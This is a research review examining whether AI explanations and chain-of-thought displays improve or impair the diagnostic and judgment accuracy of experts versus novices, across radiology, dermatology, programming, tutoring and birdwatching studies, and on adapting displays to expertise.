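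But someone who ignores the AI can also meet this definition if they don't know the diseases. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time and never follows the AI has about a 78% chance of missing both photographs if the AI got two wrong. For a lay person who is right 70% of the time on the mole task, the chance is 9%. A less knowledgeable group will therefore tend to have a larger share of people who miss every photograph the AI got wrong, even if nobody in either group defers to the AI.

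The same flaw also affects the study's finding that the people who deferred most had been the least accurate on their own. Among lay people, unaided accuracy was 65.8% for the deferential participants and 72.5% for the others. Among physicians, the adjusted difference was 19 points. Zewe reports this as a sign that the people who deferred most were the worst at the task. That may be true, but the definition would produce some difference of this kind even if skill had no effect on how much people deferred.

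Columbia DBMI says that resilience increased directly with clinical experience, but the preprint's figures are less regular. Compared with participants who had one to three years of medical experience, the deferential share was 4 points lower among those with five to ten years, 16 points lower among those with 10 to 20, and 3 points lower among those with more than 20. The 4-point and 3-point differences are not significant. Participants' ratings of their own knowledge of skin disease gave a clearer result, perhaps because they reflect task expertise more closely than years of practice do.

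### Seeing the AI's answer first

The order in which people saw the AI's answer made almost no difference to their final accuracy. The two orders differed by about half a point among lay people (p = 0.650) and 2 points among physicians (p = 0.572). However, people in the human-first order still had the AI's answer in front of them when they gave their final answers, while people in the AI-first order had to remember it.

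Xu and colleagues found a larger share of deferential participants in most of the groups that saw the AI first. Among lay people, the share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, but after adjustment for other differences the increase was not significant with any display (p = 0.067 to 0.170). Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with the text display. The paper's main text has no p-value for this increase, and so few physicians saw the text display that 19 points is only a few people.

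The researchers call this clear evidence that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. That seems too strong, because final accuracy did not differ and the measure of deference is unreliable. The advice may still be right, and other experiments have tested it more directly.

The order also limits what the study shows about physicians' resistance to AI errors, because the evidence for it comes from physicians who had already made their own diagnosis when they saw the AI's. In a clinic, the AI's diagnosis and reasons may already be in the patient's record when a physician opens it. If the 19-point increase is real, that physician would be more likely to follow a wrong suggestion than the physicians who answered first.

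## Whether step-by-step reasoning helps or hinders specialists

The physicians in the skin experiment seldom knew the diagnosis to begin with, so their accuracy could not fall much. Radiologists who diagnose from CT and MRI scans are closer to the kind of expert the reversal effect describes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 did better than those who saw a short answer. This is the strongest evidence so far against a reversal among specialists, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

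### The radiology experiment

The radiologists worked in the United States and averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Their cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis without seeing any answer options. The researchers left out cases that their own panel of radiologists considered too easy or too difficult.

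The researchers ran the experiment online in late November 2025, but with a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. They randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. A control group of 24 had no AI. Another 24 saw GPT-4's standard output, a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. A group of 30 saw a differential diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The other 23 saw a chain of thought, which GPT-4 wrote when asked to explain its diagnosis step by step.

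One patient was a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and signs of cancer in her liver and spine. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye. The standard output took three sentences to reach a diagnosis of metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma in the eye. The chain of thought began with metastatic ocular melanoma and then listed six reasons, most of them facts from the case description. The differential diagnosis listed five options, none of them melanoma, so a radiologist who picked one would have been wrong.

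As this example shows, the standard output could contain more than a prediction. It averaged 63 words and sometimes included a reason. The chain of thought averaged 189 words and, at least in this case, gave the answer before the argument. It was a tidy justification, unlike the hundreds of steps that a newer reasoning model can generate. The experiment therefore mainly compared a short explanation with a longer one, rather than an answer alone with an answer plus reasons.

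| What radiologists saw | Accuracy of GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% (80% if any of the five counts) | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Chain of thought | 80% | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

The chain-of-thought group did 7.2 points better than the standard-output group (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points better than the differential-diagnosis group (p = 0.004). If redundant text overloads specialists, the chain-of-thought group should have done worse than the standard-output group, because it had three times as much to read. Length alone doesn't explain the results, since the differential diagnosis was slightly longer than the chain of thought and helped least.

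### How much of the gain came from the reasoning

The 7.2-point advantage over the standard output matters most for the reversal view, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the 12.2-point advantage over no AI. The smaller advantage has a confidence interval of 0.3 to 14.2 points, and its p-value of 0.040 would not be significant after correcting for comparisons among the three formats. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, this advantage was significant only at the 10% level.

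GPT-4 was also right more often with a chain of thought (16 of the 20 cases) than with the standard output (15). One more correct answer could add up to five points to the score of a radiologist who would otherwise have missed that case. Better advice could therefore account for most of the 7.2 points, even if the reasoning didn't improve anyone's judgment.

In one of two checks for this, the researchers restricted the comparison to cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format. On these cases, the radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis, 89.6% with the standard output and 77.6% without AI. The chain of thought no longer had a significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues object that this check excludes the cases in which GPT-4's support made the most difference.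 It also leaves very little data, since the percentages fit a subset of only eight cases. GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all of them, given how well the groups with AI scored.

Their other check was a regression that kept all the cases and controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a radiologist making a correct diagnosis were still about 1.66 times as high with the chain of thought as with the standard output (p = 0.016). For a radiologist who is right 89.6% of the time, that would mean an increase of roughly four points, to about 93.4%. The difference in the restricted comparison was also about four points, so the two checks differ in statistical significance but give similar estimates of the benefit. When GPT-4 was right, the longer explanation probably helped a little.

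### Whether radiologists caught more errors

Spitzer and colleagues argue that the steps helped because radiologists who could see them were better able to tell when to follow GPT-4 and when to override it. They tested this by measuring how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's.

| GPT-4's advice | Standard output | Differential diagnosis (first of five) | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
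| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The chain of thought seems to have made radiologists more selective than the differential diagnosis did, but it did not help them reject wrong diagnoses compared with the standard output. They gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with the chain of thought, and in 25.0% or 30.6% with the standard output. The verification view predicts that experts will use displayed reasoning to find errors, but there is no sign of that here.

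These two formats differed most when GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis but an incorrect explanation. Radiologists agreed with 94.0% of these diagnoses when they saw a chain of thought and 81.2% when they saw the standard output. If they were checking the argument, its flaws should have made them more doubtful. Perhaps they recognised the diagnosis once GPT-4 had named it and had enough supporting detail to overlook the mistake. Agreement with wrong diagnoses was barely higher with the chain of thought, which suggests that the longer text wasn't simply more persuasive.

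There were too few errors to decide between these possibilities. The 23 radiologists in the chain-of-thought group each saw only four wrong diagnoses, and these were not all the same cases that GPT-4 got wrong in the other formats. Also, nobody gave a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 may have made the mistake independently rather than deferred to it.

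The differential diagnosis produced a much more striking result. When its first choice was wrong, radiologists repeated it between 63% and 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, so radiologists stop looking for others. They cite Baruch Fischhoff's research on fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. He found that people who study such a diagram tend to overlook causes it leaves out. It's surprising that this format misled radiologists most often, because doctors routinely use differential diagnoses to avoid settling on an answer too early. The conditions view explains this better than either of the other views, since the radiologists were equally expert in every group.

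GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists, so no format produced complementary performance. The radiologists who saw a chain of thought would have done better on these cases by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. Most of their improvement came from agreeing with correct advice.

### Specialists in their own fields

A radiologist who mostly reads brain scans may know little about livers, so Spitzer and colleagues looked at 66 radiologists with a subspecialty, such as neuroradiology or abdominal imaging, using only the cases that matched it. GPT-4's reasoning was most likely to be redundant for these specialists.

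Specialists still gained from seeing a chain of thought. They scored 13.0 points higher than specialists who had no AI (p = 0.003), compared with gains of 7.9 points for those who saw the standard output (p = 0.057) and 3.7 points for those who saw a differential diagnosis, which was not significant. The chain of thought's lead of about five points over the standard output is slightly smaller than in the whole sample and rests on fewer judgments, so it could be due to chance. But the error would have to be fairly large for the true effect to be the substantial loss that a full reversal requires.

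Among the 57 radiologists who described themselves as generalists, the chain of thought also did better than the standard output, though the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.0504). Specialists and generalists can't be compared cleanly because participants could choose more than one field, and at least 22 must have been in both groups. The chain of thought also tended to do best both among radiologists with less than 12 years of experience in the field and among those with more. But the researchers split groups of about 24 people in half, so only a very large difference between the halves would have been visible. The data are more useful for ruling out serious harm to specialists than for telling whether they benefit less than generalists.

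### Arrows on chest X-rays

The radiology experiment had no novices, so it tests only what the reversal view predicts for experts. An earlier study by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, included both groups. It recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them.

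Each physician reviewed eight patients. Every case came with written findings and a proposed diagnosis, and half also had arrows on the X-ray pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis. The researchers told some physicians that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. In fact, a senior radiologist on the research team had written all of it, and all of it was correct. The physicians then said whether they agreed with the diagnosis.

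The arrows raised non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 points (p = 0.042) and radiologists' by 3.4 points (p = 0.120). This pattern fits a fading benefit rather than a full reversal, because the radiologists still did slightly better with the arrows. Even the fading is uncertain, since the two groups' gains differ by only about two points, well within what chance would produce.

The radiologists also had little room to improve. With arrows and advice they believed was from an AI system, they were right 94.6% of the time. They did much worse on the most difficult X-ray, and Gaube and colleagues noticed that the arrows seemed to help them considerably there too. The icons in Lee's harder chemistry task did the same for the more knowledgeable students.

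The advice was always correct, so anyone who agreed with it was right, and the study can't show whether the arrows would have made anyone accept a wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment with the same materials, physicians often failed to reject incorrect advice. But always-correct advice is a reasonable test of the reversal view's most distinctive prediction, that redundant guidance makes experts less accurate even when the AI is right. The radiologists showed no sign of this. However, an arrow takes only a moment to look at and demands much less working memory than a page of argument.

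### Oncologists and programmers

In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten lung-cancer specialists and ten other doctors, including trainees and general oncologists, predicted whether patients' disease would be brought under control. They made each prediction first unaided and then with a statistical model's prediction and a display of the factors behind it. Sensitivity, the share of positive cases identified, rose from 68% to 83% for the specialists and from 77% to 90% for the other doctors. Both improvements were significant, but no one saw the model's prediction without the explanation, so the prediction alone may have produced them. The doctors also identified slightly fewer negative cases, which suggests that part of the gain came from saying yes more often.

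Evidence from outside medicine is less encouraging about explanations. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. The programmers judged assertions (lines of code that check whether a program's output is right) written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some assertions came with a plain-English comment on what they checked, and some of these comments were inaccurate.

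The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Even accurate comments did not significantly improve their judgments, although the programmers took longer with them (115 seconds, compared with 94 with no comment). Comments that left out part of what an assertion checked made the programmers less accurate than accurate comments did, and more confident than no comment did.

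One function was supposed to return the items that two lists share, without duplicates. GPT's incorrect assertion for it failed if one of the lists contained the same item twice. Only 10% of the programmers caught the mistake, while 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function. To find the mistake, a programmer has to think of a list with a repeated item and work out what happens. A comment that restates the code in English doesn't do that for her. When ten other programmers thought aloud while judging assertions, they used a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong. Fok and Weld's theory would predict that these comments were of little use, because a description of the code doesn't show whether the code is right.

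Years of experience, skill in Python and practice in writing assertions did not predict how accurate the programmers were. Kaufman and colleagues don't report whether the comments helped experienced programmers more or less than others, so the experiment doesn't test for a reversal. It does show that specialists can spend time on a correct explanation without benefiting from it.

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* found a trend towards harm among only 38 people, who averaged 114 points with explanations and 125 without (p = 0.087). They worked alongside an AI agent instead of judging its answers.

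### Why radiologists gained and skin physicians did not

The next table lists the experiments that tested whether adding an explanation to AI advice made specialists more accurate. For comparison, it also includes physicians who diagnosed skin disease, although few of them had much expertise in that task.

| Experiment | Readers | What the explanation added | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
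| Spitzer and colleagues | 47 radiologists | Chain of thought instead of a short answer, both by GPT-4 | +7.2 points (p = 0.040) |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists on cases in their own field | The same | About +5 points |
| Gaube and colleagues | 106 radiologists | Arrows on the X-ray | +3.4 points (p = 0.120) |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 86 programmers | Comments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | No significant change |
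| Xu and colleagues | Primary care physicians | Written reasons by GPT-4V | −8.1 points (not significant) |

The results for radiologists and skin physicians seem to conflict, but chance could account for much of the gap. The confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points for the radiologists and from about −21 to 4 for the skin physicians. A benefit of two or three points in each experiment would fit both intervals. If the difference is real, several features of the experiments could have produced it.

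The radiologists knew their task much better than the skin physicians did. The chain-of-thought group accepted more than 90% of GPT-4's right diagnoses, which made up 80% of the cases, so it must have been right at least 73% of the time. It did worse than GPT-4 alone, which was right 80% of the time. Since the group did 12.2 points better than the control group, radiologists without AI must have been right in roughly 60% to 68% of cases, compared with 11.5% for the skin physicians. A person who can't name a disease may still recognise it when somebody else names it, but she needs to know what it looks like. The radiologists usually did, whereas many of the skin physicians may have had no clear picture of pityriasis rosea to compare with the text. The readers who knew more about their task were the ones who gained from the reasoning, which is the opposite of what the reversal view predicts.

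The radiologists and the skin physicians could also check different things. The radiologists had a written case history, and much of GPT-4's reasoning connected facts in that history to the diagnosis. In the melanoma case, a reader could confirm from the history that the patient had been blind in the affected eye and had masses in her liver. The reader then only had to judge whether those facts supported the conclusion. The skin physicians had only a photograph, so they had to interpret the image again to check a claim about the shape or colour of a rash.

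An experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, suggests that this matters. Everything needed to answer such a question is on the page. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw a language model's explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its predictions. The model alone got 60% right, so this was complementary performance, which the radiologists never achieved. People with the explanations also corrected 47.5% of the model's errors, more than any other group, which shows that an explanation can help readers when the model is wrong as well as when it is right. The participants weren't described as specialists, so the result is better evidence about the task than about expertise.

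The texts were quite different. GPT-4 made the diagnoses that it explained to the radiologists. For the skin physicians, it wrote short bullet points supporting a separate classifier's diagnoses, which they may have found unconvincing even when the diagnosis was right. The skin physicians also received the same diagnoses with or without the text, whereas the radiologists received slightly more accurate diagnoses with the chain of thought. That difference in accuracy alone could explain up to five of the 15 points between the two results.

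The experiments don't show which of these features matters most, because all of them changed at once. Researchers could separate expertise from the rest by giving radiologists and general physicians the same cases and diagnoses and varying only whether they see the reasoning. Gaube and colleagues' study nearly did this, but it used arrows instead of an argument and included no wrong advice.

### Newer reasoning models

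All the language-model explanations in the table came from GPT-3.5 or models of the GPT-4 generation. Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing specialists who saw a current model's full reasoning with specialists who saw only its answer. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, which used a simplified hiring task, leaves open how experts would respond. They might rely on the AI less because they trust their own knowledge, or more because the reasoning uses their field's authoritative jargon.

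In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients talked to an AI system before seeing a primary care physician. The researchers did not show the physicians the system's reasoning traces, mainly because these were too long to read before an appointment. They also argue that the traces would be unlikely to improve diagnosis, since the confidence the model expressed in them was unrelated to whether it was right. That is a good reason not to judge the model's accuracy by its tone, but it doesn't show that physicians would learn nothing from the medical content of the steps, and the study did not test this.

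Longer reasoning is not necessarily better. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* compared two models from 2025 on medical questions without answer options. DeepSeek R1 wrote longer chains of reasoning but got 80.9% right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 88.9%. R1's mistakes included circular logic and overthinking, which a specialist who read far enough might notice. Most of Gemini's wrong answers were ones a reasonable clinician could have given.

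If that is typical of newer models, specialists will see fewer errors, but each one will be harder to catch. Researchers will also find it harder to study how well specialists catch these errors. If a model is right 89% of the time, 20 randomly chosen cases would contain only about two mistakes, half as many as the radiologists saw with GPT-4's chain of thought.

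## Anchoring, overriding and time

Displayed reasoning could make an expert's decisions worse through distraction, anchoring or overriding. Suppose an accountant has to decide whether a client can deduct the cost of a trip, and an AI system gives her its answer with a page of reasons. Matching its steps to her own may distract her from the date on a receipt. A fluent argument for yes may anchor her, changing her mind when she was about to say no. Or she may override a correct answer because she notices a clumsy step in the AI's argument.

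Cognitive load theory describes only distraction. Anchoring and overriding depend on how much weight the accountant gives to the AI's answer, and they could happen even if she had working memory to spare. So even a full reversal wouldn't show that the theory explains why experts did worse.

### How to tell them apart

The table shows how each kind of harm would change an expert's decisions, compared with what she would do if she saw only the AI's prediction.

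| Harm | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | Time and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Less accurate, or unchanged on easy cases | Less accurate, or unchanged on easy cases | More |
| Anchoring | Agrees more, so more accurate | Agrees more, so less accurate | More or less |
| Overriding | Agrees less, so less accurate | Agrees less, so more accurate | More or less |

Average accuracy can hide anchoring and overriding. If the reasoning persuades half of a group of experts and irritates the other half, the group's average may not change.

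A good experiment would record each expert's own answer, then show her the AI's prediction either alone or with its reasoning. It would then record her final answer, how long she took and how much effort she reported. If her final answer was wrong, the first would show whether she had given up a correct judgment. Other experts should see the AI's answer immediately, since answering first may weaken the anchoring. A group without AI would show how often experts make the same mistakes unprompted.

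Extra time is a drawback, but it doesn't prove that the displayed reasoning distracted the accountant. She might spend another minute rereading steps she already knows or finding a real mistake, and only her decisions can show which.

### Tutors who rejected correct advice

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues asked 47 trained tutors and 48 non-tutors to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. Effective praise is specific and credits effort, such as "You kept checking until you found the mistake" rather than "Good job, you're so clever". Everyone first completed a short training module on these rules.

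Each participant judged 20 responses with no AI and 20 with each of four displays. All four displays included a verdict from the June 2023 version of GPT-4. One showed only the verdict, and the others added written reasons, highlighting of the relevant words, or both. The researchers chose the responses so that GPT-4 was right 80% of the time, and always on the first five.

The first figure in each cell is for tutors and the second for non-tutors. The "No AI" row shows how both groups did on the same kinds of response without seeing GPT-4's verdict.

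| Display | Accuracy | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right | Seconds per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% / 71.4% | 51.6% / 53.6% | 25.1% / 22.3% | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Bare prediction | 70.3% / 74.2% | 66.0% / 75.5% | 20.6% / 13.4% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| With written reasons | 72.6% / 74.8% | 75.0% / 79.7% | 15.6% / 11.5% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
| With highlighting | 70.7% / 76.2% | 65.4% / 79.2% | 20.2% / 9.9% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
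| With both | 72.9% / 76.8% | 71.8% / 83.9% | 16.0% / 8.3% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

Chen and colleagues count an error as over-reliance when the AI was wrong and as under-reliance when it was right. Tutors who saw no AI output still erred on 51.6% of the cases the AI got wrong, and this measure counts those errors as over-reliance. Seeing the bare prediction therefore accounts for about 14 points of the 66% error rate among tutors who were shown it.

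Non-tutors followed the AI more closely than tutors did and did better overall. When shown only the AI's prediction, tutors rejected 9.5 percentage points more of its wrong verdicts than non-tutors did, but also 7.2 points more of its right ones. Because the AI was right 80% of the time, the tutors' scepticism changed their accuracy by 0.2 × 9.5 − 0.8 × 7.2 = −3.9 points, the whole gap between the groups. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same scepticism would have put the tutors about one point ahead.

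The written reasons reduced this overriding. Tutors rejected 15.6% of the right verdicts when they saw reasons and 20.6% when they didn't. They also accepted more of the wrong verdicts when they saw reasons, 75% compared with 66%. Anchoring would produce this increase in agreement with both right and wrong verdicts. Across all participants, both effects were significant (p = 0.004 for each).

Neither written reasons nor highlighting significantly changed accuracy. Tutors scored 2.3 points higher with written reasons than with only the prediction, so there is no sign of an expertise reversal. When shown written reasons alone, tutors and non-tutors no longer differed significantly in how much they relied on the AI, so the reasons seem to have made tutors behave more like non-tutors.

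Both formats slowed participants down. With written reasons, tutors and non-tutors each took about three-quarters longer than with the bare prediction. The tutors also made fewer errors when the AI was right, which suggests that the extra reading didn't distract them badly. The researchers didn't measure mental effort, though, and judging by their statistics, they kept only 58 of the 95 participants in the main analysis of times after removing extreme values.

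It is doubtful that this experiment compares experts with novices. Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the non-tutors, perhaps because the training module had taught everyone the same rules. The tutors were also younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39 for the non-tutors. They had a professional reason to trust their own judgment but no measurable advantage at the task, so they may have overridden the AI more out of confidence than knowledge. The benefit of AI also did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.341).

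Some of the tutors' errors may also have been defensible, since the two senior tutors who supplied the correct answers disagreed on some of them and a learning scientist had to decide.

### Birdwatchers who gave up correct answers

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, measured expertise more directly. They tested 136 people on six birds and used the scores to split them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Participants then named the species in 12 photographs, first alone and again after seeing an AI's answer with an explanation.

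The AI was right about six of the 12 birds. Some participants saw a one-sentence description of the bird's markings, written by an image-description model that was not a large language model. Others saw the three photographs that the system rated most similar. Half the explanations were incorrect, split evenly between right and wrong answers.

Morrison and colleagues recorded people's first answers, so they could measure overriding and anchoring separately. They counted how often people who were wrong at first switched to the AI's right answer; a low rate indicates overriding. They also counted how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong; a low rate indicates that the AI's answer pulled people away from a correct judgment.

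Experts improved from 48% to 57% with descriptions and from 46% to 55% with photographs, and both groups achieved complementary performance. Non-experts improved far more, from 6% to 46% with descriptions and from 8% to 43% with photographs, but they could have reached 50% by copying every answer.

The experts still fell well short of what was possible. An expert who is right 48% of the time and can always tell when the AI is right would reach 50% + 50% × 48% = 74%. The experts scored 17 points below that, so they must have rejected right answers, accepted wrong ones, or both.

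Experts kept their correct answers significantly more often than non-experts did. This is weak evidence that expertise protects people, because the non-experts, like the less accurate group in the skin-diagnosis experiment, had few correct answers to lose. If the non-experts' accuracy was the same on every kind of case, the 28 who saw descriptions gave only about ten correct first answers in total on the birds that the AI got wrong. Morrison and colleagues also report that experts switched to the AI's right answers less often than non-experts did, but for written descriptions, the coefficient in their regression table has the opposite sign.

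When the AI was wrong but all three photographs showed the species it had named, bird experts kept their correct answers only 29% of the time. They kept them 57% of the time when at least two of the photographs showed other species. Consistent photographs apparently led experts to abandon most of their correct identifications, even though they had already committed to them. With written descriptions, whether the explanation was correct made no significant difference to how often experts kept a correct answer (p = 0.41).

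These experts were right less than half the time on their own, so many of their correct answers may have been tentative. We also can't tell whether the explanations made experts more likely to defer to the AI than its answer alone would have, because nobody saw the answer without an explanation.

### Whether experts should answer first

If anchoring is the main danger, an obvious remedy is to ask experts for their own judgment before showing them the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, reports that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to make a provisional judgment first. It cites an earlier experiment with the same result, but also one in which judging first improved predictions only marginally and another that detected no anchoring. In the skin-diagnosis experiment, judging first made almost no difference to final accuracy.

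Answering first may also encourage overriding. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews earlier research in which experts who judged first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even when the AI was more accurate than they were. The advantage of answering first therefore depends on how accurate the AI is, just as the tutors' scepticism would have helped only with a less accurate system. The review also reports that people who saw the AI's recommendation first decided faster and felt more confident.

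Spitzer and colleagues suggest the opposite in their paper on radiologists. They say a language model's explanations may work best early in the diagnostic process, because previous research found that suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but did little if they came afterwards. Their own experiment did not vary the timing.

They cite *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a trial by Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014). In it, 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England each diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. The GPs read a short introduction to each patient and then asked for more information, such as test results or details of the patient's history. One group worked without support. A second, the early group, saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking anything. A third, the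 late group, gave a diagnosis first and then saw the diagnoses that their questions had not yet ruled out.

The GPs were right 63% of the time without support, 69% with the early list and 65% with the late one. Only the early list was significantly better than no support (p = 0.027). Kostopoulou and colleagues report no direct test of the four-point difference between the early and late groups, and the confidence intervals for their accuracy overlap (66% to 73% and 62% to 70%), so the result doesn't establish that early suggestions are better than late ones. They also found no sign that the GPs' experience affected their accuracy or how much the lists helped.

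Even if early suggestions are better, this doesn't conflict with the research on anchoring, because the advice was so different. The early list contained 17 diagnoses on average, in random order and with no argument for any of them, so a GP could not simply accept it as someone can accept an AI's answer. The list also always included the right diagnosis, whereas GPT-4's ranked lists of five sometimes omitted it. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's lists often repeated a wrong first choice.

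The GPs also had to decide what to ask. Kostopoulou and colleagues designed the early list because doctors think of a few possible diagnoses within seconds, and these influence which questions they ask and how they interpret the answers. If a GP thinks only of a chest infection, she may never ask the question that would reveal a blood clot in the lung. Groups with and without the list asked a similar number of questions, so if the list improved their questioning, it must have changed which questions they asked. A list can't help in this way when someone already has all the information, as the birdwatchers and radiologists did.

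Researchers in both areas assume that people find it hard to give up the first answer they consider. An expert may therefore stick to the AI's mistake if she sees its answer first, or to her own if she answers before seeing it. The second risk is why Kostopoulou and colleagues expected late suggestions to have less effect. The findings conflict only if a neutral list of possibilities is treated as equivalent to a reasoned argument for one answer. Spitzer and colleagues come close to treating them as equivalent when they apply the trial to explanations from language models.

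A follow-up by Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, tested early lists in more realistic consultations. When 34 GPs saw actors playing patients, their accuracy rose from 49.5% without the list to 58.3% with it (p = 0.003). Consultations took 14.4 minutes with the list and 13.7 without it. The difference was not significant, so a list of 16 to 22 diagnoses doesn't seem to have distracted the GPs much. The follow-up didn't test a late list, so it adds no evidence about timing.

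*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of order by giving clinicians a version of GPT, customised for collaboration, as either a first or second opinion. Clinicians who consulted it first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than those using conventional resources, and those who consulted it second scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders was not significant (p = 0.22). Even with similar average scores, there could have been more anchoring in one group and more overriding in the other.

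Another design comments on the hypotheses that the user enters and never recommends an answer. *Can Less Be More?* (De Vries, Franke and Schrills, 2025) compared it with a system that recommended and defended a single diagnosis and treatment. In the study, 11 physicians and 10 medical students assessed forearm fractures in children, using scripted advice in place of a real AI.

The data from De Vries and colleagues can't support their suggestion that only the students relied too much on the system without recommendations. None of the differences between the physicians and the students was significant, including the one for cases with wrong advice (p = 0.211). With 21 people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The note to the results table is also inconsistent about which system a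 positive figure favours, so even the direction of the differences is unclear.

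## Fitting the display to the reader's expertise

If displayed reasoning helps novices and hurts experts, an AI system could show it to novices and give experts only the answer. Education researchers have proposed the same approach for teaching, with beginners getting full guidance that is withdrawn as assessments show they know more. Trials of this approach have mostly gone well. Researchers have also begun to build AI systems that adapt their answers to the reader, but so far they have mainly measured how much readers like the text.

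### Testing learners and withdrawing help

An ordinary exam takes too long to repeat every few minutes during a lesson, so Kalyuga and his colleagues devised a rapid test. A learner sees a problem for a limited time and gives only her first step of the solution. For 5(x + 1) = 20, a beginner might write 5x + 5 = 20, while someone fluent might go straight to x = 3. Skipping steps is a sign of expertise in the task. In algebra, geometry and word problems, scores on the rapid test correlated with scores on conventional tests at up to 0.92 (1 would be perfect agreement), and the test took as little as a fifth of the time.

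In another version, the learner sees possible steps from various stages of a solution and quickly says whether each is correct. On problems about motion and graphs, the results correlated at 0.71 and 0.75 with what researchers observed as the same students solved problems. This version is closer to an evaluator's task, which also involves deciding whether someone else's step is right.

In *Rapid dynamic assessment of expertise to improve the efficiency of adaptive e-learning*, Kalyuga and Sweller (2005) built the first-step test into an online algebra tutor for high-school students. A student's score at the start determined how much of each solution she saw worked out. She took another short test at the end of each stage. If she passed, she moved on to problems with fewer worked steps, and otherwise she repeated the stage. Students with this tutor gained 0.46 standard deviations more knowledge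 than students whose lessons did not adapt. The advantage was 0.55 when Kalyuga and Sweller also took into account how difficult students found the tasks.

These trials are better evidence for the whole package than for withdrawing help on its own, because making students repeat a stage they haven't mastered could raise their scores even if seeing every step didn't hurt experienced students.

The usual way to withdraw help is fading, which removes the worked steps one by one. In backward fading, the first example is complete, the second leaves the last step to the learner, the third leaves the last two, and so on until the learner solves the whole problem. Forward fading removes the first steps first. According to *Comparing Static Fading with Adaptive Fading to Independent Problem Solving* (2006), backward fading generally leads to better learning. Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill (2003) write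 in *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* that fading is reliably better than pairing complete examples with problems at helping learners solve problems similar to the ones they studied.

Fading is harder to apply to an AI's argument. It works for learners because they have to supply the missing step, but someone evaluating an AI's answer can accept it without doing so. The missing step may also contain the mistake. If the AI assumes the wrong tubing when calculating a drip rate and omits that step because nurses know it, an experienced nurse may see that the rate is wrong but not why.

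### AI systems that estimate expertise

*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) tried to infer people's expertise from the wording of their queries and from their typing speed, pauses and corrections. Forty students used a chatbot to research topics in chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their own expertise from 1 to 5 before each query. GPT-4.1 then estimated these ratings from the wording and typing data. One expert's request to be told everything about two scheduling methods read like a beginner's, but the expert typed the technical terms quickly and without hesitation, and the system classified the query correctly.

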